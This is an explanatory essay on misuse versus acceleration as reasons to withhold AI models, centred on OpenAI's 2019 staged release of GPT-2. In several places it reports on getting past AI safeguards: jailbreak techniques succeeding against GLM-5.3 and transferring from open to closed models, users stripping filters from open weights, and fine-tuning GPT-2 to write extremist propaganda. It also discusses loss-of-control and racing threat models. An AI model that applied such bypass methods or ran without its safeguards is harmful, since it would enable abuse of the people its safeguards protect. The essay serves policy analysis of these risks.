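# Misuse and acceleration as reasons to withhold AI, and how public debates over openness confuse them

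## What is the difference between fearing misuse and fearing acceleration?

People who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes withhold a model or research finding, or argue that others should have. Two of the reasons they give are misuse and acceleration. Someone who fears misuse expects people to use the model or finding to do harm, through cyberattacks, fraud or abuse. Someone who fears acceleration expects the release to speed up progress at the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems at a given time, leaving less time for safety research and for institutions to adapt. Both fears can lead to the same decision, but they depend on different facts, so evidence that settles one may have no bearing on the other.

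In 2022, for example, a group of volunteer researchers called EleutherAI put its language model GPT-NeoX-20B online for anyone to download. The model had 20 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and to its makers' knowledge it was the largest of its type yet made public. Other groups published papers about their models but mostly did not release the models themselves. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) explained why they had broken with this custom and answered two objections.

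The more common objection was that public access would lead to harm. They replied that the companies and governments rich enough to train large models were far more likely to do large-scale harm with them than a random individual was. The other objection was that the release might speed up "capabilities research", the work of making AI more powerful. They replied that the labs pushing capabilities hardest already had stronger models, and that the most valuable knowledge, that language models improve when developers make them larger, was already public.

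Each reply addresses only one of the two fears. Someone worried about a fraudster who has no good model won't be reassured that the leading labs have better ones. And if governments are the likeliest wrongdoers, that doesn't affect how soon the next generation of models arrives. Black and colleagues also limited their reasoning to their own case, writing that it "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release".

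### Two causal chains

The fear of misuse is that some people will use what a developer releases to harm others. The objection concerns only the damage these people could not have done with the tools and information they already had, which writers on the subject call the marginal risk. If that risk is close to zero, the misuse objection fails, however unpleasant the model's output may be.

Open weights make this chain easier to complete. A model has open weights when anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters, often without getting the training data or code. According to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a hostile user can then run the model with new code that leaves out the developer's content filters. They can also fine-tune the model, training it a little further on chosen examples, to add harmful abilities or restore ones that the developer had removed.

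A current argument about misuse concerns GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that the model can build complete cyber exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. They argue that attackers now have an ability they lacked before, though they are not neutral, since they work at Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu. Anthropic had earlier given its own model with such abilities, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a limited group, so that defenders could find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. Giving defenders a head start helps against misuse but would do little for someone worried about the pace of AI research.

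People who fear acceleration worry that a release will lead other developers to build better systems sooner, or to ship them with less testing. Rivals might learn a technique from the release, notice the demand for it, or feel pressure to match it. The resulting harm may come from a system that did not exist at the time of the release and that the original developer played no part in building.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) calls this "acceleration risk" and divides it into racing that lowers safety standards, the spread of bad norms, and accelerated AI timelines. OpenAI treated this risk separately from disinformation, weapons and cybersecurity, and studied it differently. To study weapons, testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. To study acceleration, OpenAI recruited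 forecasters with good track records and asked how changes to the launch would affect the wider field. They predicted that either waiting another six months or running a quieter publicity campaign would reduce acceleration. OpenAI described its forecasting as experimental, and such forecasts are weaker evidence than a side-by-side test. Still, the acceleration OpenAI worried about would have come from a launch in which it sold access to GPT-4 but nobody could download the weights.

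Acceleration can make frontier AI arrive earlier or make its development more hurried, and these are separate outcomes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes hurried development, in which companies feel pressure to answer a competitor's breakthrough with releases of their own and often cut planned safety evaluations short. Without that pressure, their models might have come out in the same year anyway, but better tested. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, addresses timing. It considers a future in which AI systems speed up AI research itself, and warns that people may then have "very little calendar time to react". The paper is not about releasing models, but it explains why people who fear acceleration are afraid of losing time.

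*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a mathematical model of racing labs, starts from a scenario in which AI development at full speed passes through its most dangerous phase in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent. These figures are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They illustrate the fear of acceleration but are not evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

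### Two tests

The two fears differ in whether they depend on users meaning harm. The complaint about GLM-5.3 would no longer apply if nobody who downloaded the model meant harm. OpenAI's worry about acceleration still would, because benign customers are enough to cause it. In its own analysis, the company found that GPT-4 would most likely affect other countries by raising demand there for competing products.

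Suppose the release did not affect AI progress because no developer changed its plans in response. The worry about acceleration would no longer apply, but the complaint about GLM-5.3 would be unchanged.

Some objections fail both tests. A critic might say that a release will speed up the field, which will then give criminals much stronger tools. That argument depends on both faster progress and bad users, so an opponent can answer it by refuting either part. Other objections pass both tests, which suggests that they concern something else. Because the tests only sort arguments, it takes evidence about a person to find out whether they hold both fears, or state one and act on the other.

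### Concerns that belong to neither

Four concerns survive both tests, and people often mistake them for misuse or acceleration.

Catch-up means that a particular rival closes the gap with the leader, whether or not the frontier itself moves faster. In a July 2026 statement about Chinese open-weight models, Anthropic said its primary concern was that authoritarian governments might build more powerful AI than the United States has, and that whether the models have open weights is irrelevant to this concern. Misuse and faulty alignment came second. The statement also discussed distillation, in which a developer gives a model some of another model's abilities by training it on the other's outputs, without needing its weights. In Anthropic's view, distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it or past it. If so, distillation produces catch-up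 without acceleration, at least until the leader speeds up in response. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* also described catch-up when it reported researchers' view that China's embrace of open weights is narrowing the gap.

Catch-up and misuse are harder to tell apart when states are involved. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work, Shevlane points out that many people would count surveillance and warfare by governments as misuse, but there is no consensus on where to draw the line.

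Diffusion is the speed at which existing AI reaches users. People easily confuse it with acceleration because they use the verb "accelerate" for both. In its discussion of the economy, the *GPT-4 Technical Report* predicts that GPT-4 will "accelerate development of new applications". These applications are built on AI that already exists. A person who fears they will eliminate jobs is therefore objecting to diffusion, and could make the same objection if frontier AI stopped advancing.

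Norm-setting means withholding something not very dangerous in order to practise or establish caution for later, more dangerous work. It comes up in the dispute over GPT-2, a language model OpenAI held back in 2019, and in the forum thread *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad*. One contributor to the thread did not mind any recent or near-future release in itself but strongly objected to the policy "that says releasing model weights is a good idea", since future models would be more competent. Another wanted developers to state in advance when they would stop. Showing that today's model is harmless does not address either contributor's concern.

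Commercial advantage is the least flattering of the four reasons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) observed that AI researchers who withheld results at that time usually did so for intellectual property reasons. It asked anyone adopting new restrictions to state their reasons publicly so that outsiders could evaluate them. EleutherAI's *Why release a large language model* says that it costs large corporations little or nothing to put their models behind a paid interface and claim that this contributes to safety. That may be true, but it does not establish their motive, because a restriction can both make money for a company and protect the public.

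Loss of control is harder to classify as misuse or acceleration. It means that an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and people can no longer correct or stop it, and a release can lead to it through users or developers. A user could cause it by downloading a very capable model and running it without protections. A contributor to *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* feared this for sufficiently advanced models: "someone will just run the AIs without those safeguards". That person may be careless rather than malicious, so the objection still applies if every user is benign, even though it depends on what users do. Developers could cause it without any outside user if competition leads them to build a dangerous system before anyone knows how to control it.

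An argument can answer the fear of misuse without answering the fear of acceleration. The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten, that open models add only a limited risk of takeover because the best closed models are about six months ahead. If the leading companies had their own systems under control, those systems could use the six months to warn people and prepare. This addresses the fear of misuse, but it assumes that the leading companies learn to control their systems in time. People who fear acceleration doubt that they will, and Alexander himself writes that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

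### Where the distinction comes from

Some of the vocabulary is older than the debate about AI releases. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. Among the types he catalogued, an enemy hazard arises when information strengthens an enemy, and a competitiveness hazard when it strengthens a competitor. A development hazard arises when progress in a field of knowledge creates capabilities with bad consequences "independently of any particular extant competitive context".

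Misuse and acceleration do not match the categories in this list. Bostrom counted a technology that lends itself to abuse by many individuals, groups or states as a development hazard, and such abuse is plainly misuse. The enemy and competitiveness hazards correspond more closely to catch-up. Bostrom distinguished harms that depend on an existing rivalry from harms that do not, and he called this distinction "somewhat vague".

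The acceleration argument appears in the paper in a passage about weapons. If a country is far ahead in military technology, and its secrets leak faster the further ahead it gets, new inventions add little to its lead. They mostly speed up both sides' progress, perhaps to a level of technology at which wars are more destructive. If there is also a limit to what can be invented, the followers eventually reach it and the lead disappears. Bostrom concluded that such a country might do best to advance the frontier as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. In 2017 Bostrom turned to openness in AI development itself.

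The writing on AI publication norms that followed was mostly about misuse. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019) starts from growing concern about the misuse of research. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe studied whether publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. They considered direct, intentional harm and set aside "structural risks" such as military instability and unemployment. Shevlane later divided the risks into accidents, misuse and structural risks. Acceleration fits best under structural risks, since no single user does anything wrong, but that category is far wider. A reader of this literature could easily conclude that misuse was the only reason to withhold research. The papers on GPT-NeoX-20B (2022) and GPT-4 (2023), however, treated acceleration as a separate problem.

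### What a release contains and whom it serves

"Releasing a model" can mean several things. Shevlane describes a custom in which AI researchers publish a paper and are expected to add their code, the trained model and any new dataset. The trained model's weights are a long list of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Finding them is the expensive part, because training can take weeks and a great deal of money.

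Shevlane and Dafoe argue that a publication makes the most difference to people who can apply it but could not have discovered it themselves. They call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", which shifts with what researchers publish. A scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that could not quite reach it alone. Code matters more to less capable groups, because experts can rebuild it from the paper. Weights matter most to people who cannot afford the training. The table extends this reasoning to the two fears, and its grades are judgements rather than measurements.

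| Item | Use to someone who wants to do harm | Use to a developer of more advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | High: the model works at once, and the user can remove its safeguards | Low for leaders with stronger models; higher for labs that train it further |
| Training code | Low without money for computing power | Moderate: it saves engineering time |
| Training data | Usually low; high if the data teach a harmful skill | Moderate: some companies keep their best data private |
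| Description of the method | Low, unless the method is itself an attack | High |
| Bare news that something works | Very low, though it may draw attention to a possibility | High for well-funded groups that had not yet tried |

The news in the bottom row can help other developers even though it contains no instructions. Bostrom distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough to cause harm. He wrote that the "mere demonstration" that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others likelier to succeed in building one. The post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) likewise argues that the hard part of technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved. EleutherAI applied the idea to GPT-3, OpenAI's next model after GPT-2, and claimed that more than 99 percent of the damage from its release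 was done when the paper came out. It wrote, "The only secret was that it was possible." The percentage is rhetoric, and EleutherAI was defending its own plan to release a similar model, but it also named six large models from other organisations to illustrate that well-funded groups were acquiring such capabilities.

If this is right, a lab that publishes a detailed paper but withholds the weights does something to limit misuse and very little to limit acceleration, while a lab that releases the weights of an unremarkable model does roughly the reverse.

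The pattern has exceptions, because weights can be a starting point for further training and outsiders sometimes improve on what they download. A contributor to *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator around which hobbyists and researchers developed new ways to steer, combine and cheaply fine-tune models. The person who started the thread thought that merging language models in this way had essentially no effect. Astral Codex Ten similarly says that people with open weights can use a model "but not improve upon it".

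There are also exceptions in which a method directly helps attackers. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* describes a technique for defeating safeguards. Researchers developed it on two open models, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-2, and it also worked against closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

### Whether acceleration is bad at all

Few people in these debates defend fraud or cyberattacks, so they argue about how much misuse a release would add and whether defenders would gain more than attackers. On acceleration, they disagree about the more basic question of whether it is a harm at all.

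*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, credits open source with "huge technological progress" and treats this as a benefit. It warns that restrictions will leave the most powerful technology to those with the resources to train models or the willingness to steal them. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* records a similar complaint about staged release, in which developers publish successively larger versions of a model and study the effects between stages. Critics said that this could stifle the speed and growth of the field, and that a delay can prevent benefits as well as harms. On this view, slowing AI down is a harm that those who favour caution have to justify.

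Others accept part of the worry but doubt the conclusion. One participant in *Sometimes people say releasing model weights is bad* thought that open releases probably do increase investment, but that more products and a more gradual rise in AI abilities might be mildly good. They also thought that, for now, the safety research made possible by open models outweighs the harm. In 2022, Black and colleagues similarly acknowledged the risk of acceleration but judged that the benefit of giving ethics and safety researchers access outweighed it. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI gave concern about acceleration as one reason for spending six months on safety work before launching GPT-4.

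Delaying AI progress is valuable if safety researchers and regulators would use the extra time well. Otherwise, it mainly postpones whatever good the technology brings. Two people can therefore agree that a release brings the next generation of AI six months closer but disagree about whether that is a reason to hold the release back.

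## Why did OpenAI hold back GPT-2 in 2019?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research lab in San Francisco, announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on the text of 8 million web pages to predict the next word. It could continue a few opening lines for a page or more. In one sample it wrote a news report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes and invented a biologist and his university.

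AI researchers normally shared their models, so OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 started an argument that lasted the rest of the year. OpenAI explained its reasons at length, and some of its staff later gave interviews, so there is much evidence about whether fear of misuse or of acceleration motivated the decision.

### The reasons in the announcement

OpenAI held back GPT-2 mainly because of concerns about misuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it attributed the decision to "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It expected people to use such models for misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked social media posts, and spam and phishing. It also mentioned biased language, which can hurt people without anyone intending it but, like misuse, is unrelated to the pace of AI research.

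OpenAI also wanted to give the AI community more time to discuss the implications of GPT-2. It knew that other researchers could rebuild the model, but believed that its strategy would limit how many organisations did so at first. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) similarly says that OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt to large language models. This was time before an existing ability became widely available, whereas people who fear acceleration are talking about the time left before more powerful AI arrives.

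The last reason was norm-setting for later models. OpenAI quoted its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, which predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and thought GPT-2 might be an early instance. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and hoped the case would help AI researchers develop publication norms. The Charter's wording is broad enough to cover a fear of moving too fast, but the precedents OpenAI cited, from biotechnology and cybersecurity, were debates about research with "clear misuse potential".

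### The remark about slowing AI down

The announcement mentions the pace of AI progress once, after discussing how malicious actors might combine fake text with fake images, audio and video, and calling for better countermeasures. OpenAI observed that the techniques used to generate such fakes are central to AI research, so nobody can control research in these areas "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole".

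In context, this reads as a warning about the downside of controls, though quoted alone it could pass for a proposal to slow AI down. OpenAI said only that controls and a slowdown go together, not whether the slowdown would be worth it. But it went on to recommend that governments monitor the effects and spread of AI and measure how fast its capabilities were advancing, and it did not ask anyone to slow down. The post also invited people excited about "cutting-edge language models" to apply for a job.

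OpenAI's later report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), more clearly counted faster research as a benefit. Its list of the beneficial uses of such models noted that earlier language models had "accelerated NLP research and applications". NLP is natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language.

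### What OpenAI kept and what it published

OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code. It published code for generating text, a small version of the model with 117 million parameters (about 8 percent of the full size), and a paper describing the method and test results.

OpenAI's choice of what to withhold fits a fear of misuse. It kept back the weights, which would have been most useful to an unskilled spammer, but gave rival labs the method, the model's size and a description of how it had chosen the data (web pages that Reddit users had linked to and others had voted up). OpenAI also wrote that it expected performance to rise "with more compute and data", so competitors knew what to try next.

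OpenAI acknowledged that others had already suggested larger models would do better, but GPT-2 made the point hard to ignore. Soon after the announcement, Ryan Lowe, a doctoral student at McGill University and former OpenAI intern, wrote in *OpenAI's GPT-2* that he found no new algorithm in the work and thought its contribution was to show how strong a scaled-up model could be. A lab that wanted to avoid speeding up the field would have had more reason to keep quiet about that finding than about anything else in the work.

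The withheld dataset and training code are a partial exception, since releasing them would have saved other developers some work, though not much. A student who rebuilt the model that spring estimated that the code OpenAI published was about 80 percent of what he needed. By August, according to OpenAI's timeline, the chip company Nvidia had trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times the size of the original. OpenAI had still not released the full GPT-2, so keeping the weights private had not stopped others from building larger models.

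### What people inside the lab said

Members of OpenAI discussed the decision, under pseudonyms, in interviews for the doctoral thesis on how AI researchers share their work. One senior member recalled that staff spent much of 2018 experimenting with GPT-2 and wondering whether they had made "deep fakes for text". Some people advised against releasing it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, the senior member used it in an airport to generate fake news about Brexit and the singer Miley Cyrus shoplifting. He showed his colleagues samples and noted how few attempts each had taken, and they became more worried.

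These are fears of misuse, but he also described the decision as partly symbolic. Staff had asked themselves what would happen if the lab took a stand and departed from the usual practice. Another member of the lab, who had helped write *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, said that acting on publication norms was harder than talking about them.

Competition played a part in the decision. In January 2019, researchers at Google published a post about a related model in which they named the generation of realistic, long articles as an exciting application. The senior member took this as a sign that other labs would soon discuss the technology, and he wanted OpenAI to frame the discussion first. He worried about how Google would present text generation, but the thesis does not quote him as wanting to delay Google's research.

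He came closest to discussing acceleration when he said that AI progress was rapid and would get faster. He argued that if researchers did not start changing their publication norms while the change still looked like a joke, they would not be ready when it mattered, perhaps five years later. He treated the speed of progress as a reason to practise caution early, but did not claim that holding back GPT-2 would slow progress.

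The announcement, the later reports and these interviews contain no evidence that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 to slow AI progress. People can leave things out of interviews, especially when defending a decision that drew ridicule, so an unspoken motive remains possible, but it would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's decision to publish the method. In emails from 2016, OpenAI's founders discussed becoming less open, and its 2023 GPT-4 report treats acceleration as a separate risk, but neither is about GPT-2.

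### Nine months of staged release

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, but in May it announced a staged release of the larger versions of GPT-2. It later made small corrections to the sizes it had reported for the three smaller models.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters, as first stated | Corrected figure | OpenAI's account at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 124 million | Larger versions withheld because of possible misuse |
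| May | 345 million | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

OpenAI listed some of the factors it had weighed for the May release, including how easily various users could produce coherent text, how much human help the model needed, what people were already doing with it, how strongly people wanted it for good purposes, and how soon others might publish something similar. It did not list the effect on the next generation of AI.

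Meanwhile, outside researchers were studying how convincing GPT-2's text was. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had the model continue a real *New York Times* article, picked the most readable results and showed them to members of the public. OpenAI reported in August that in one group, 72 percent judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real ones. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

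A follow-up study left out the human selection, because someone running a large disinformation campaign might not have time for it. On a ten-point credibility scale, the 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Solaiman and colleagues noted that readers often noticed errors but explained them away, so the larger models' better accuracy made less difference than one might expect. OpenAI cited the small gap between the top two scores as a reason to release the full model. This is an argument from marginal risk, because the 774-million model was already public and the full one would add little to what a propagandist could already do.

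The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI built a detector that identified the full model's text with about 95 percent accuracy in a test where half the samples were machine-written. On a real website the share would probably be much lower. If one post in a hundred were machine-written, and the detector misclassified about 5 percent of both human and machine posts, it would wrongly flag about five human posts for every machine-written post it caught. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system might need at least 99.9 percent accuracy. An adversary could also train the model further to disguise its output. When Solaiman and colleagues tested an earlier, simpler detector on text from a version of GPT-2 they had fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, its accuracy fell to 76 percent.

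Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They fine-tuned it on four sets of extremist writing (white supremacist, jihadist Islamist, Marxist and anarchist), and it produced propaganda for each ideology.

OpenAI also looked for actual misuse by monitoring public websites and forums where people had previously organised disinformation or hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 but no sign that any of them were writing code to do so. Most of them seemed to know little about machine learning, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers thought press coverage had prompted the discussion. If so, OpenAI's warning had drawn the attention of some of the people the company was worried about.

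This kind of monitoring works best on amateurs. Solaiman and colleagues divided potential wrongdoers into people with few skills, people able to build a tool such as a spambot, and well-funded groups, such as state-sponsored ones. They considered the last group the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2, and the hardest to observe. They knew that several governments had experimented with the model, and they concluded that staged release had mainly affected the other two groups.

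### The critics and the fears they answered

Most critics in 2019 responded to the fear of misuse. Anima Anandkumar, then director of machine learning research at Nvidia, argued that enough was already public for malicious people to reproduce GPT-2. VentureBeat reported her view that withholding it would do little to stop them, while hurting students and academics who had the least access to computing power. Her argument was not about acceleration. If replication was as easy as she said, other large labs could also reproduce GPT-2, so having the weights would have made little difference to how fast they moved.

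In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, fast.ai co-founder Jeremy Howard estimated the cost of replicating GPT-2. OpenAI's previous model had needed eight graphics processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80. A server with eight processors rented for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000 for a month. Trial and error might double that. Someone prepared to wait ten months could buy eight processors and train the model for about $20,000.

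Howard concluded from these calculations that the public would probably have at least a couple of months to prepare, which he welcomed. He also concluded that the most dangerous users, such as a foreign government trying to swing an election, could easily spend $100,000, while many of the people who might build defences could not. His analysis considered only attackers and defenders. He expected that releasing the model would bring malicious use sooner and that withholding it would leave fewer defences, and he admitted that he did not know whether release or withholding was better.

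The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, complained that OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. A security researcher who finds a flaw keeps it secret until the software's maker has fixed it, and then publishes it. Nobody could fix society's vulnerability to fake text that way, and OpenAI had given no date for a full release. EFF wanted academics to have the full model so they could study the dangers.

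EFF also feared that other companies would follow OpenAI's example, leaving a field that resembled "an arms race between corporate giants". People who fear acceleration use similar language, but they usually worry that publication will intensify the race. EFF expected secrecy to do so, and it objected mainly to the loss of shared knowledge.

Lowe took misuse more seriously than the other critics. He argued that automatic text generation would let people who could not afford to hire thousands of commentators run large disinformation campaigns, and would let governments expand the ones they already ran. He was unsure whether GPT-2 itself warranted caution. He mainly complained that machine learning researchers had no shared standards for judging this, and he suggested a workshop and a safety checklist.

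Some critics, including François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, accused OpenAI of staging the affair for publicity. OpenAI had shown the model to journalists before most researchers could see it. Lowe replied that outsiders could not know OpenAI's motives. He believed the people he knew there cared about the effects of their work, and he thought the issues deserved attention even if greed or hype had been the main motive.

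Some of OpenAI's defenders cited the need to set norms as much as the risk of misuse. In The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, the Stanford student Eric Zelikman warned that people could use GPT-2 to fake public support for a cause. He thought someone would probably post a copy within months, but he still supported withholding it, partly because he believed the field needed to practise on "lower-consequence examples" before it faced harder ones.

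CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, later recalled that many machine learning researchers had criticised the decision, while people in AI policy had mostly approved, "even if this particular work was not especially risky". Much of the disagreement arose because the researchers were disputing the danger of GPT-2, while the policy specialists were applauding a precedent. Acceleration hardly came up, so if the debate confused two reasons for withholding a model, they were misuse and norm-setting.

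### Two copies

Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, came to take both reasons seriously within a week. On 6 June 2019 he announced that he had rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and planned to publish it. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. Google had given him the computing time, which he valued at about $43,000. He later told an interviewer for the doctoral thesis that he had seen OpenAI as a big organisation hoarding information, and that making something forbidden had seemed exciting.

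The next day, Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, spoke to Leahy about how people might misuse the model. Clark gave details that the announcement had left out, such as Russia's disinformation on social media when it annexed Crimea. Leahy became more concerned but still leaned towards releasing the model.

Leahy changed his mind after a call with a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group in Berkeley that works on the safety of superintelligent AI. The researcher did not think releasing GPT-2 would do much direct harm, but he worried that developers of far more powerful systems would rush to release them before making them safe. He saw OpenAI's caution as a first step towards better habits. Leahy did not want to become the famous example of someone who broke the norm, and on 13 June he announced that he would keep the model private.

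That conversation contains the closest thing to an acceleration argument in the episode. The researcher wanted future AI development to be less hurried, and he saw setting norms as the way to achieve that. But he did not work for OpenAI, and he was not suggesting that one more copy of GPT-2 would bring advanced AI closer.

Leahy's copy also turned out to be much weaker than the original. In *Addendum* (2019), he wrote that his main arguments still held, because someone might use his model as a starting point for a better one, and publishing it would undermine his message in any case. A weak model poses less risk of misuse, but releasing it would still have broken the norm.

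That August, by contrast, Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues published the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter copy in *OpenGPT-2*. Its scores were similar to the original's on most tests. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students at Brown University with no previous experience of language models. They estimated the cost of training at about $50,000, the same as Howard's first figure, and Google again supplied the computing power.

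They defended the release as a measure against misuse. They argued that delay did little to stop attackers, since so many people could build a copy, while researchers needed large models to detect fake text. They relied on work by Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, who had built a fake-news generator called Grover and found that it was good at recognising its own output. Cohen told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding GPT-2 slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication.

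OpenAI's later experiments weaken the argument that researchers needed GPT-2's weights to build detectors. Solaiman and colleagues got better results from a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model not designed to generate text, than from one built on a version of GPT-2 of equivalent size. Such a detector learns from samples of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI had released a large set from all four models in May. Researchers did need the weights to study what an attacker could do by fine-tuning the model, but OpenAI could give them to selected partners, as it did with the Middlebury group.

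By the end of September anyone could download the Brown students' copy or a slightly larger model from the software company Salesforce. The doctoral thesis estimates that OpenAI achieved a delay of roughly four to seven months. After that, withholding the original could do little to prevent misuse, but OpenAI did not release it until November. OpenAI acknowledged that larger models were already available and explained that it had kept to its plan in order to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process", so its justification in those last weeks was almost entirely norm-setting.

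### GPT-2 in hindsight

GPT-2 seems harmless now, but that alone does not show that OpenAI was wrong to withhold the full model in 2019. By 2024, a programmer could train the smallest version in 90 minutes for about $20 (Willison, 2024, *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*).

This partly answers the fear of misuse. OpenAI expected people to automate fake news and spam, but nine months of monitoring revealed little beyond talk. For the first six of those months, however, the public had only the two smallest models, so we can't infer from the monitoring what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. The monitoring also could not detect misuse by the governments and professional groups that Howard and OpenAI considered most dangerous.

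Five years later, Clark, by then at Anthropic, reconsidered the decision in an essay. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing such forecasts to stock market bets, where an investor can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Clark had also come to see a problem with using imagined future risks to justify present policy, but he still supported the announcement's advice that governments should monitor AI more systematically.

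The harmlessness of GPT-2 is a weaker objection to norm-setting, since people who wanted to practise caution had reason to choose a case where mistakes would do little harm. In 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that the field would need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research before it built artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI was creating one. Whether other developers followed the example is a better test, and several did that year. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk of fake news was exaggerated but held back its larger model out of respect for its colleagues. The practice was still fragile. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion, and someone leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

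An unnecessary alarm can also make people slower to believe the next one, which damages the norm the alarm was meant to establish. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

We can't infer from the lack of misuse whether GPT-2 accelerated AI development. Even if spammers had no use for it, GPT-2 could have led other labs to train larger models. Nvidia trained one within six months, and in 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, which was more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. The idea of scaling up was already circulating, so these models might have appeared just as soon without GPT-2. If GPT-2 did speed them up, the most likely cause was the paper, which OpenAI published the day it announced the model.

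## What do AI companies mean when they cite competition and safety together?

OpenAI's founders encountered the fear of acceleration three years before GPT-2. When they launched the lab in December 2015, they promised to make AI widely available. The journalist Steven Levy asked whether this would help a villain he called Dr. Evil. Sam Altman, the lab's co-chair, replied that most people are good and that many AI systems together could stop the occasional bad actor. He was more worried about a single AI far more powerful than all the others.

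### Dr. Evil and Dr. Amoral

Six days after the launch, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that Dr. Evil was the wrong villain to worry about. He wrote that for anyone at all to be able to control the first superintelligent AI would be better than we have any right to expect. He asked readers to imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI until he is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first.

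Skipping the tests is quicker, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join the careful team and put it far enough ahead to have time for testing. If that team publishes its research, Dr. Amoral can download the plans and turn on the machine while Dr. Good is still checking it. Openness therefore lets "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research.

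The fear here is that acceleration will lead to loss of control, even though Dr. Amoral wishes nobody any harm. The argument depends on AI being hard to control and on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from crude to far beyond human ability in about a month. Alexander accepted that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. He also allowed that misuse would matter if AI improved very fast but stayed obedient, because people would then have to worry about Dr. Evil.

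On 2 January 2016 someone sent the essay to Elon Musk, the lab's other chair, and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues. The *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* include the reply from Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, who accepted much of the reasoning. He wrote that if a hard takeoff happens and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would make it easier for "someone unscrupulous" with enough computing hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk answered "Yup."

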